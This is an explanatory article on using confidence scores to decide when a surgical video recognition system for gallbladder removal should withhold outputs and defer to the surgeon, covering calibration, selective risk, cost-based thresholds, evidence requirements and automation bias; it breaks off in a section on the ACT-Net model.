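# Using AI Confidence Scores to Decide When a Surgical Video System Should Defer to the Surgeon

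## Surgical video recognition, confidence scores and what a gate does

Surgical video recognition uses computer models to identify, from footage of an operation, which instrument is in view, what the surgeon is doing with it, which stage the operation has reached, and whether a required safety step is complete. The models usually attach a confidence score to each output, a number meant to rise with the chance that the output is correct. A gate is a rule that uses this score to either pass an output on or withhold it. Withholding an output is called deferring, and it leaves the judgment to the surgeon in the room or to a person who reviews the recording afterwards. A gate can help only if wrong outputs tend to get lower scores than correct ones.

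### From the camera to labels

In minimally invasive surgery, the surgeon works through small incisions and watches a screen showing video from a thin camera called an endoscope. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022), in *Computer vision in surgery*, note that the surgeon loses part of the sense of touch and relies instead on a magnified, high-definition image. A model receives the same video, frame by frame. Open surgery is harder to analyse because the surgeon's movements block the camera.

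Much of the research concerns laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder through small incisions. The operation is common and follows a fairly standard course, and several collections of labelled recordings are public. One widely used collection, Cholec80, contains 80 recordings of operations by 13 surgeons at the University Hospital of Strasbourg. Each second of video is labelled with a phase, one of the main stages of the operation. *Extended KAFR* (2026) lists the seven phases in Cholec80: preparation, dissection of Calot's triangle (the small area where the gallbladder's duct and artery run), clipping and cutting of the duct and artery, dissection of the gallbladder from the liver, packaging, cleaning and coagulation, and retraction of the gallbladder.

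Models label these phases well on average. *Shifted Window Temporal Transformer for YOLO-Guided Phase Recognition in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Surgery* (2026) reports 92% accuracy on 47,625 frames. But 77% of those frames come from the two long dissection phases, where the model does best. About a third of the frames it labelled as cleaning and coagulation belonged to another phase. Clipping and cutting, the phase that contains the irreversible step, makes up 6% of the footage, and 16% of the frames the model gave that label belonged to another phase. So the errors a gate would have to catch cluster in particular parts of the operation.

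A finer description labels each action with a triplet of instrument, verb and target, such as hook, dissect, gallbladder. *TRCoRSurg* (2026) describes the usual label set for gallbladder removal as 100 selected combinations of 6 instruments, 10 verbs and 15 targets. A frame often shows more than one action, since one hand may hold tissue aside while the other cuts. Researchers score this task by average precision, a 0 to 100 measure of how well a model ranks true examples of a class above false ones. On full triplets in CholecT50, a set of 50 gallbladder removal videos, *SurgMotion* (2026) reports 39.54 for a model trained specifically on surgical video. A system therefore makes many errors on this task that a gate could withhold.

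Judging a safety step is a different kind of task because the model must decide whether the surgeon has done something well enough. Accuracy alone can be very misleading here. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 general-purpose and medical models that can read images, without training them on the benchmark's tasks. These included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the largest commercial models. Three of the 17 models reached 71.2% accuracy in grading the main safety step of gallbladder removal. Giving every patient the most common grade for each criterion produces exactly the same accuracy, and the three models' agreement with the surgeons' grades was no better than chance.

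### The critical view of safety

That safety step is the critical view of safety, and it exists because two tubes near the gallbladder look alike. The gallbladder drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon must clip and cut the cystic duct and the small artery beside it but leave the common bile duct intact. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025) describes the typical accident, in which the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, then clips and cuts it.

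Before clipping anything, the surgeon should therefore meet three conditions:

- two tubular structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder;
- the hepatocystic triangle (roughly the area of Calot's triangle) is clear of fat and fibrous tissue;
- the lower third of the gallbladder is free from the liver bed.

All three must hold at once. If the surgeon cannot meet all three, the safer course is to stop dissecting there and finish the operation another way. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a small series of 41 patients. The surgeons could not obtain the view in six, each time because of dense scarring, and removed only part of the gallbladder in those patients. None of the 41 had a bile duct injury.

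Bile duct injury is rare but serious. Abdallah and colleagues put major injuries at 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) found that among older Americans on Medicare, 0.23% needed surgical reconstruction of the bile duct within a year of laparoscopic gallbladder removal, compared with 0.72% after robotic removal. The injury can cause bile leaks, narrowing of the duct, repeated infections and progressive liver damage. Repair often means joining the duct directly to a loop of intestine. *Management of Iatrogenic Bile-Duct Injury After Cholecystectomy, 1995–2025* (Piriianu, Toma and colleagues, 2025) reports complications in 22.7% of injured patients and death in 2.9%.

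Serious injuries occur in only 0.23% of operations, so a test set of 300 operations would contain fewer than one on average. Researchers who test recognition systems therefore count wrong labels instead, and can only infer that fewer wrong labels would mean fewer injured patients.

How much harm better seeing could prevent depends partly on how many injuries misperception causes. Mascagni and colleagues attribute 97% of major injuries to an illusion of visual perception, and Abdallah and colleagues give a range of 71 to 97% for misread anatomy. Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same number for a different claim in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*, about a competition organised by an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons. They say the critical view prevents over 97% of major injuries when surgeons carry it out properly. The claim about causes is better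 supported, because surgeons can misread the anatomy while trying for the view. Piriianu and colleagues trace more than 70% of injuries to misidentification even where surgeons pursued the view.

Alapatt and colleagues cite studies in which surgeons could achieve the view in 90 to 95% of operations, and others in which they did so in only 10 to 15%. They attribute the gap to the subjectivity of the judgment and to surgeons' overconfidence. Their competition asked models to judge the three conditions during the 90 seconds before the surgeon placed the first clip, when a correct warning could still change what happens.

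### Where a confidence score comes from

The cheapest source is the model's own output. A phase model ends by assigning each of the seven phases a probability, with the seven adding up to 1, and the largest of them can serve as the confidence score. An alternative is entropy, which takes in the whole list:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of phase k, and a higher H means more doubt. Frames with the same top probability can differ in entropy. Suppose one frame gets 0.5 for clipping and 0.5 for dissection, while another gets 0.5 for clipping and 0.1 for each of five other phases. Both have a top probability of 0.5, but the entropy is about 0.7 for the first and 1.5 for the second, where the doubt is spread over more phases. Neither measure needs extra computation. Errors in the model's probabilities affect both, however, and Rabanser (2025) notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*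 that the top probability tends to be too high on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs.

A second source of confidence scores is disagreement between models. Developers can train several models from different random starting points, run them all on the same frame and measure how far their answers spread. If five models give clipping probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.35, the average is about 0.70, the same as if all five had answered 0.70, but the standard deviation is about 0.30 instead of zero. Running five models takes five times as much computation, which matters for live video. A less demanding variant, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps one model and switches off a random part of its network on each of several runs. Many systems average each label's probability over the runs and use the largest average as the score, so disagreement lowers the score but isn't reported separately. The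 weakness of the whole approach is that models trained on the same footage can agree on the same mistake.

The remaining option is to train a separate scorer to predict whether the recognition model is right. *Instance-preserving graded semantic reporting for surgical action triplets* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a very small network of fewer than 14,000 parameters. The recognition model stays unchanged, and the scorer receives its class probabilities along with the size and sharpness of the outline around each instrument. The scorer is trained on recordings that the recognition model had not seen, because the scorer needs errors to learn from and the recognition model makes unusually few on its own training footage. The scorer can pick up patterns that the top probability misses, for instance that a certain verb is often wrong when the outline is small. However, it needs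 labelled mistakes, and it has no particular ability to detect kinds of mistake that were absent from its training examples.

Whatever the source of a confidence score, someone has to specify which prediction it applies to. A model may correctly recognise the hook and the dissecting motion but misidentify the tissue. Confidence in the instrument is therefore a separate score from confidence in the whole triplet of instrument, action and tissue, and a gate that uses the first in place of the second will let errors through.

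### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can be good in two separate ways. Calibration measures how closely the scores match the share of outputs that are correct, so with perfect calibration, 90% of outputs scored 0.9 are right. Ranking measures how consistently correct outputs get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the exact values.

Two hypothetical models each label 1,000 frames and get 800 right. Model A gives every frame a score of 0.80. It is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of its outputs are correct, but its scores are useless to a gate, which can only pass every frame or none. Model B gives each correct output 0.99 and each wrong one 0.97. These scores are poorly calibrated, because they imply an error rate of one or two in a hundred when the actual rate is 20 in a hundred. Yet a gate with its threshold at 0.98 would withhold all 200 errors and nothing else.

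Real models fall between these extremes, but the example shows why a common repair does little for a gate. Developers often recalibrate a model after training by fitting a curve that adjusts its raw scores to better match how often it is right. If the curve always rises, the frames stay in the same order, and a gate that keeps the top 80% keeps the same frames. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make this argument formally and test it on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small everyday photographs. They tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw class scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities and can change the order slightly. It clearly improved calibration but barely changed the distance from a perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance most. The photographs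 have nothing to do with surgery, so the size of the gain may not carry over, but a curve that always rises preserves the order of frames in any footage.

Calibration still matters to whoever sets the threshold. A surgeon or hospital that wants only outputs with at least a 95% chance of being right can set the threshold at 0.95 only if the scores match the actual chance of being right. If the scores rank outputs well but are poorly calibrated, someone has to find the right threshold by testing on labelled recordings, and repeat the tests when the cameras or patients change.

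The Brier score, a widely used measure, mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and its target, so lower is better. With a target of 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, model A scores 0.16 and model B scores 0.19. Model A has the better score even though its confidence scores cannot support a gate and model B's support a perfect one. A low Brier score is desirable, but it does not establish that a gate would catch errors.

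The target need not be a plain yes or no. Alapatt and colleagues had three surgeons judge each condition of the critical view and state their own confidence between 0 and 1, and they combined the answers into a soft target:

y = ⅓ Σ (0.5 + (lᵢ − 0.5) · cᵢ)

Here lᵢ is 1 if surgeon i considers the condition met and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is that surgeon's confidence. A surgeon with no confidence contributes 0.5 regardless of their vote. If two surgeons vote yes with confidence 0.8 and 0.6 and the third votes no with confidence 0.4, their contributions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the target is the mean, 0.67. A model that outputs 0.9 for this frame incurs a penalty of 0.054, about twice the 0.028 for a model that outputs 0.5. The measure therefore favors outputs that reflect the panel's uncertainty. It cannot detect when all three surgeons are confident but wrong about the anatomy.

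### Coverage and selective risk

Judging a gate requires two numbers together. Let N be the number of inputs and τ the threshold. The gate passes an output when its score is at least τ.

coverage = (outputs with score ≥ τ) / N

selective risk = (wrong outputs with score ≥ τ) / (outputs with score ≥ τ)

Coverage is the share of all inputs for which the gate lets an output through. Selective risk is the share of those outputs that are wrong. Either number is easy to improve alone. For example, a gate that passes only one very easy frame has a selective risk of zero, but its coverage is too low to be useful.

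Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 frames, an error rate of 20%. The gate defers 200 frames, of which 120 are wrong, and passes the other 800, so coverage is 80%. The 800 include 80 confident errors, meaning wrong outputs whose scores are high enough to pass, so selective risk is 80/800, or 10%. The gate has halved the error rate in the outputs that reach the surgeon, but it has also withheld 80 correct outputs.

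Whether that is a good result depends on what other gates could do at the same coverage.

| Gate that defers 200 of 1,000 frames | Wrong outputs deferred | Correct outputs deferred | Confident errors passed | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40 | 160 | 160 | 20% |
| Gate in the example | 120 | 80 | 80 | 10% |
| Perfect ranking | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A gate that picks frames at random does not change the error rate. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance to the bottom row, ten percentage points here, the selective classification gap, and they trace it to several causes. Some inputs are ambiguous, as when smoke hides the tissue or experts disagree about the label. The model may be too weak for the task, the scores may order the frames badly, or the test set may be too small to place the threshold reliably. The footage in use may also differ from the footage the model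 was developed on, which is called distribution shift. Better scores can correct the ordering but cannot resolve ambiguity in the frames.

Distribution shift is a particular concern in surgery because hospitals differ in cameras, instruments and technique. Rabanser and Papernot studied it using a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images, and using photographs that they corrupted to increasing degrees. As the shift grew, the gates fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve, and more of the errors had high confidence scores. A threshold that gives 10% selective risk at one hospital may therefore not give 10% at another. Some later methods try to guarantee an error rate under stated conditions.

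Raising the threshold catches more errors but also discards more correct outputs. If a stricter gate in the example deferred 400 frames and caught 160 of the errors, selective risk would fall to 40/600, or 6.7%, but the number of correct outputs lost would rise from 80 to 240. The stricter gate therefore catches only 40 more errors while losing 160 more correct outputs, whereas the first gate caught 120 errors and lost 80 correct outputs. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the loss of a correct output.

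Another difficulty is that the arithmetic counts frames, while surgeons care about events. At one frame per second, 1,000 frames are about 17 minutes of operating. The same selective risk could come from 80 isolated confident errors that nobody notices, or from 80 consecutive seconds, just before the surgeon applies the clip, in which the system wrongly confirms the critical view.

### What happens to a deferred output

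A gate can do three things with an output that it does not pass, and they differ in whose time they take and when.

The mildest response is to stay silent, so that the label disappears from the screen or never appears. Silence takes none of the surgeon's attention, but its meaning depends on the rest of the display. If a system shows a message only when it confirms that the critical view is complete, silence leaves the surgeon roughly where they would be without the system. If it shows a message only when something is missing, the surgeon may read silence as approval, because the screen looks the same whether the system found nothing missing or withheld a warning. A silent gate can also withhold only part of an output, as Xue and colleagues do when they keep the instrument and the verb but drop the doubtful target.

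A gate can instead prompt the surgeon to look. Abdallah and colleagues recommend routine time-outs at several points in gallbladder surgery, including one just before the surgeon clips and divides the duct and artery, to pause and check the landmarks again. A low score on any of the three conditions could prompt that pause or lengthen it. Mascagni and colleagues also suggest that a system could automatically request backup or a second opinion when an operation departs from its expected course. Interruptions are disruptive, however. In the example above, a separate prompt for each of the 200 deferred frames would mean about one every five seconds, so a usable system has to merge neighbouring frames and prompt the surgeon only when the answer matters.

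The third possibility is to mark the footage for review after the operation. This doesn't distract the surgeon, but it can't help the patient during the operation. It can help the department learn and direct scarce expert time to the recordings that most need it. Mascagni and colleagues describe work by Berlet and colleagues, who found that clusters of frames with the wrong phase label could point to complications such as bleeding or trouble retrieving the gallbladder. The model fails on these events because they produce unusual images. However, Berlet and colleagues knew which labels were wrong, while a gate has only the confidence scores. It would flag the same stretches of video only if the model's confidence dropped during the complication.

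## The safety argument for handing uncertain cases to the surgeon

A physician who meets an unusual case will often ask a colleague. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that medical software likewise needs the option of answering "I don't know", so that clinicians can seek more expertise or collect more data. They point out that four of the most widely cited medical models since 2016 lacked this option.

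For surgical video, the argument has five steps:

1. A recognition system sometimes gives a wrong output.
2. A wrong output can lead the surgeon into a mistake that he or she would not have made alone.
3. Wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence scores than correct ones.
4. A gate that withholds low-scoring outputs therefore lowers the error rate among the outputs that reach the surgeon.
5. When the gate withholds an output, the surgeon decides at least as well as without the system.

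If all five hold, a gated system does less harm than an ungated one. Whether it is also better than no system depends on how much good the passed outputs do.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured it in 259 hospital clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. On a set of decisions where nearly all the AI's predictions were wrong, they chose correctly 62% of the time without the predictions and 50% of the time with them. The clinicians were not treating live patients, but the results support the claim that a wrong output can be worse than none.

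The decision whether to clip and cut the cystic duct is a good test of the argument because the stakes are high. Suppose a system labels the critical view of safety "complete" or "incomplete" just before the first clip. A wrong "complete" may encourage the surgeon to cut the common bile duct by mistake, while a wrong "incomplete" leads to some unnecessary dissection. If the system defers, it gives no answer, and the surgeon pauses to check the anatomy.

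### A threshold from costs

Take the output "complete". Let p be the probability that it is right, E the cost of a wrong output and D the cost of deferring, and let a correct output cost nothing. Passing the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) · E, while deferring costs D whatever the truth is. Passing is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) · E < D, which is the same as p > 1 − D/E

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow introduced in 1957. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, analyses the balance between errors and rejections more fully. If a wrong "complete" is 1,000 times as harmful as a pause, D/E is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.999. The gate should therefore withhold an output with a 99% chance of being right, because its expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000, or ten times that of a pause.

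*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. A p of 0.9992 leads to the same decision as a p of 0.9999. But errors that put p on the wrong side are harmful. If outputs scored 0.999 are right only 99% of the time, letting one pass does, on average, ten times as much harm as a pause would have. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

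Another reason for separate thresholds is that some errors do more harm than others. If a wrong "incomplete" is only as harmful as two pauses, the threshold for that output is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The gate should then pass a warning that has a 60% chance of being right but withhold a confirmation that has a 99% chance, because the threshold for confirmations is 0.999. Applying 0.999 to both outputs would suppress most of the useful warnings.

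The factor of 1,000 is an assumption that combines how bad an injury is compared with a pause and how often a wrong "complete" leads to an injury. If an injury is 50,000 times as bad as a pause and one wrong confirmation in 50 causes one, the factor is 1,000. If only one in 500 does, the factor is 100 and the threshold drops to 0.99. Rabanser lists the difficulty of specifying such values among the main obstacles to using gates in practice, since they depend on medical knowledge and on the preferences of the people involved. A hospital that does not want to quantify how bad an injury is can set a maximum error rate instead. Kompa and colleagues note that either kind of rule can be converted into the other.

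Chow's rule also treats the cost of deferring as fixed, although the surgeon can be wrong too. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes plain abstention from learning to defer, a family of methods that usually model the human's performance explicitly. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* describes one approach, which automates a diagnosis only if the model's expected error is lower than the human's. If h is the surgeon's chance of error on a deferred case and, for simplicity, any output the system passes is final, the expected cost of deferring is D + h · E and the threshold becomes 1 − h − D/E.

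The nationwide study *Relationship between surgical volume and outcomes in elective and acute cholecystectomy* found bile duct injuries in 0.3% of planned operations and 0.4% of acute ones. Using 0.003 as a rough value for h lowers the threshold from 0.999 to 0.996. If surgeons misjudged 2% of the deferred cases, the threshold would fall to 0.979, because the more of these cases surgeons misjudge, the less reason there is to defer them. Injury rates are only a loose guide to h, because a surgeon can misread the anatomy and still happen to cut in the right place, and deferred cases are probably harder than average.

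### How many operations it takes to support 0.999

If every output above the threshold has at least a 99.9% chance of being right, then on average at most 0.1% of those outputs are wrong. Testing whether a system meets that standard takes a large number of operations.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the relevant arithmetic to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. If the true risk per operation is r, the chance of seeing no event in n independent operations is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

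(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. This rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues took from the statistician Hanley, gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

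For a gate, the event is a wrong "complete" that passes. No such errors in 300 operations support an error rate of at most 1%, and supporting 0.1% takes about 3,000. Since Chow's rule allows an error rate of D/E, the number of error-free operations is always about three times the cost ratio:

| Cost of an error, in pauses | Threshold | Error-free operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 30 |
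| 100 | 0.99 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 30,000 |

These numbers are minimums. They count only operations in which the gate passed a "complete", so at 50% coverage the numbers in the last column double. A single error among the passed outputs raises the 3,000 figure to about 4,700. A low average error rate also does not prove that outputs just above the threshold are good enough, because outputs with much higher scores can bring the average down.

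Eypasch and colleagues define the independent observations as patients or operations. Frames from the same operation are not independent. If scar tissue makes one patient's bile duct look like the cystic duct, it does so in nearly all of that patient's frames, and the system is likely to be wrong in all of them together. At one frame per second, the 90 seconds before the first clip supply 90 frames, so a developer who counted frames would pass 3,000 after only 34 operations. Those 34 operations, if free of errors, support a limit of about 9%. Operations performed by the same surgeon with the same camera are not fully independent either.

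Public collections of surgical video are far too small to show that a system's error rate is very low. Even a perfect record on all 80 operations in Cholec80 would show only that the error rate is probably below about 4%. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) reports that surgical models typically learn from only dozens of cases, and cases used for training can't also be used for testing.

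Counting injuries instead of wrong outputs would take even more operations. The *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* name sample size as the main problem in measuring how often these injuries happen and whether the rate is changing. To detect a fall in the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial would need nearly 16,000 operations with the system and as many without it.

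### Four conditions

The safety argument holds for the clip decision if four things are true:

- the scores rank errors, so that wrong outputs mostly fall below the threshold;
- confident errors are rare where the harm is greatest;
- the surgeon does better than the system on the deferred cases;
- the surgeon has time to notice the deferral and act on it.

Developers can check the ranking on labelled recordings, but an average over all recordings can hide confident errors in the dangerous cases. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 operations, 50 involve severe scarring or an unusual duct. The gate passes 900 outputs from the ordinary operations, of which one is wrong, and 20 from the difficult ones, of which eight are wrong. The selective risk, meaning the error rate among passed outputs, is 9/920, or about 1%, overall but 40% among the difficult operations.

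*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), in a review of earlier work, reports that medical AI models rarely abstain where it matters clinically, and that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when average calibration looks good. In *Scene graph-guided uncertainty decomposition improves confidence calibration in surgical visual question answering* (2026), Song, Xu and colleagues warn that a model may be well calibrated on whether a grasper is present but badly overconfident about whether an instrument is blocking the view of the cystic duct.

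Other results are somewhat more encouraging. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) set three gating methods to defer about a tenth of a collection of chest X-rays. The methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the images from the rare class, which made up only 3.2% of the training images. The gates therefore concentrated on the rare cases but still let more than half of them through. A test for surgery would have to report selective risk separately for inflamed, scarred and anatomically unusual patients, and the rule of three applies to each group. Three thousand operations with 5% difficult cases contain only 150 of them, and finding no errors in those 150 would support an upper limit of 2% on the error rate.

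The surgeon usually has time to decide whether to clip, because they can stop dissecting and look for as long as necessary. They do not have that time when an artery is bleeding or when a robot hands back control in the middle of a stitch. But the prompt has to appear before the surgeon applies the clip, since a warning is useless once the duct has been cut.

### Deferral at the hardest moments

The most doubtful of the four conditions is that the surgeon does better on the deferred cases, since whatever makes an image hard for the model may also make it hard for a person. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* recounts that Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries and attributed 97% to a visual illusion, a figure that is often cited. According to *When Critical View of Safety Fails*, the illusion arises mainly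 where scarring, inflammation or natural variation has altered the anatomy. A good model would also give low scores to images of such anatomy.

Surgeons do not reliably correct the illusion either. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury* reports that even surgeons who noticed something irregular did not change course, and attributes this to the human tendency to hold on to an assumption. *Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of legal claims, also finds that surgeons often fail to recognise the problem during the operation, when stress is at its highest. If the gate withheld the system's output at such a moment, the patient would be left with a surgeon who is sure of the wrong answer. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested models that can hand individual parts of a judgment to a person, and found no advantage in handing over parts that the person might get wrong.

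Deferral can also change how well people judge. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 images of galaxies that a model had deferred, as either smooth or not smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when the mix was even, and 62% when 90% of the images were smooth. After a long run of identical answers, they seem to have started doubting themselves and switched to the wrong one. Laypeople sorting galaxies are very different from surgeons, but the result means that a surgeon's accuracy on all operations, or on a balanced test, isn't a reliable substitute for their accuracy on the deferred cases.

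A surgeon who would do no better than the model on a still image could do much better over the next five minutes, because the surgeon does not have to decide from that image alone. The model must judge the frame it gets, while the surgeon can pull the gallbladder in another direction, clear more tissue, X-ray the ducts, call a colleague or abandon the planned dissection. Kompa and colleagues make this point when they say that abstention allows people to gather more data. The benefit depends on the surgeon taking one of these actions, so a department that installs a system that defers would also need to agree in advance on what the surgeon does when it defers.

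The system can also give the surgeon guidance when it defers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a system that can give the AI's answer, defer to a person with guidance from the AI, or defer without guidance. For the clip decision, guidance might be an outline around the tissue that the model could not identify. The third option exists because guidance does not always improve human performance. Poor guidance could strengthen the surgeon's illusion when the deferral was meant to interrupt it.

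### Silence as an all-clear

The argument assumes that a surgeon who gets no output decides as if there were no system. Jabbour and colleagues tested the same assumption using a better method for choosing which predictions to withhold than any real system has. They knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions they withheld were correct. In place of each withheld prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you". Before starting, the clinicians had to confirm they understood that this message expressed no opinion.

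Accuracy on these decisions was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and 62% without AI. The gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the pattern of mistakes changed. Clinicians gave unnecessary treatment about as often as without AI (41% against 40%), but they failed to give a needed treatment more often (42% against 31%), as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily, or that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the disease was absent. They conclude that hospitals should not treat deferral as a safety measure by default.

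Training may help, since the rate of missed treatment rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 points among the others. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the cause.

The tendency to read a withheld item as absent would do harm in a surgical display that lists dangers. It would favor safety in a display that lists the three conditions of the critical view, because the surgeon should not clip while any confirmation is missing. The checklist design would need its own trial with surgeons.

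### Frequent alerts

A strict threshold makes deferral common, and people start ignoring warnings that rarely matter. Even an excellent gate would have this problem, because injuries are so rare. Suppose it defers in 200 of 1,000 operations, and three of the 1,000 would otherwise end in a bile duct injury. Even if all three are among the 200, the other 197 prompts came in operations that would have gone well anyway. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would see about 20 prompts a year, but only one that mattered about every three years.

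The commentary *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* argues that software for drafting medical guidelines withholds sound advice and delays care when it abstains too readily. Chow's rule can account for this if D includes more than the minute that a pause takes. If each unnecessary prompt makes the surgeon a little less attentive to the next, D is larger and the threshold should be lower. Doubling D in the example lowers the threshold from 0.999 to 0.998.

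Limiting when the gate can interrupt is probably more effective. Abdallah and colleagues recommend a time-out before clipping. If the gate can prompt only once, during that time-out, the surgeon in the example gets a specific reason to look harder in one of every five time-outs. This works only in departments that hold the time-out. Elsewhere, each prompt is a new interruption that surgeons may well learn to dismiss.

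### What a surgeon who already decides can gain

In the operating room the surgeon makes every decision with or without the software, so a deferral seems to give back something that he or she never gave up. The possible benefit per operation, compared with having no system, is

c · [(1 − r) · g − r · l] − (1 − c) · d

where c is coverage, r is selective risk, g is the average benefit of a correct output, l is the average harm of a wrong one and d is the average harm of a deferral. A better gate reduces r. It does nothing for g, which is zero if the system is right only when the surgeon would have been right anyway. In that case the whole expression cannot be above zero unless deferral itself does some good.

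Handing uncertain cases to the surgeon might do some good, because surgeons who injure a bile duct often don't realize they have a decision to reconsider. *Cholec80-CVS*, which presents a set of labels for judging the critical view, notes that in most cases of injury the surgeons did not know what the problem was, and gives this as a reason to develop software assistance. A low score just before the clip would give such a surgeon new information. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker can cause catastrophes by ignoring colleagues' concerns. Because everyone watching the screen would see the low score, it may also make it easier for an assistant to speak up.

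A confidence score can help catch a surgeon's mistake only if the model is uncertain when the surgeon is wrongly sure. Models learn from surgeons' labels of the same kind of images, so they may learn the same visual illusion and confidently confirm the mistake. Going silent when uncertain doesn't protect against such mistakes, but prompting a further check can, provided that low scores coincide with surgeons' mistakes often enough to matter.

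### Starting with review after the operation

Many of these difficulties shrink if the gate first selects recordings for people to check after the operation. The reviewer is not under time pressure and can replay the dissection, ask a second surgeon and find out how the patient recovered.

The relative harm of mistakes also changes with recordings. If missing an error in a recording is only ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the threshold is 0.9, and about 30 error-free operations are enough to support it. A department could collect those in weeks.

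Sleep medicine offers a precedent. In *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, software divided a night's sleep into stages and highlighted the segments with high entropy, a measure of uncertainty, for an expert to review. Surgery also has the technology in place. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Medtronic's Touch Surgery software already annotates a surgical video and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the operation.

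Review can produce much of the evidence that live use requires, but it can't show how surgeons respond to a prompt while operating. A hospital that removes 300 gallbladders a year would need at least ten years to collect 3,000 operations, while ten such hospitals could collect them in one year and would test the system with each hospital's cameras and habits. Reviewers would have to label a random sample of the high-scoring outputs as well as the low-scoring ones, because reviewing only low scores would miss errors with high confidence scores.

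## Recognising instrument actions: ACT-Net and GUARDIAN

Two early systems for recognising what surgical instruments are doing, ACT-Net (2023, eye surgery) and GUARDIAN (2024, gallbladder removal), gave some measure of confidence with their outputs. Newer models are more accurate, but the ACT-Net paper compared confidence on correct and wrong outputs for each action, which is still uncommon.

### ACT-Net: confidence from repeated runs

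In *ACT-Net*, Hao, Hu and colleagues (2023) used 20 recordings of cataract surgery, in which the surgeon removes the lens of the eye and usually puts in an artificial one. Annotators directed by ophthalmologists drew a box around every action in every frame and gave it one of 49 names, such as "chop lens nucleus". At one frame per second, this came to 17,511 frames and 28,426 labelled actions. The researchers used 15 recordings for training and five for testing.

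ACT-Net works in two stages. The first finds the instruments, analyses the surrounding tissue and neighbouring frames, and outputs a location and an initial probability for each possible action. The second revises those probabilities with a diffusion model.

Diffusion models are best known for generating pictures. During training, the developers add random noise to a real example in many small steps, and the model learns to estimate the noise. To generate something new, the model starts from noise and removes its estimate step by step. In ACT-Net the example is a list of numbers, one per action, with a 1 for the correct action and a 0 for each of the others. The noisy version at step t is

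yₜ = √ᾱₜ · y₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · f(x)

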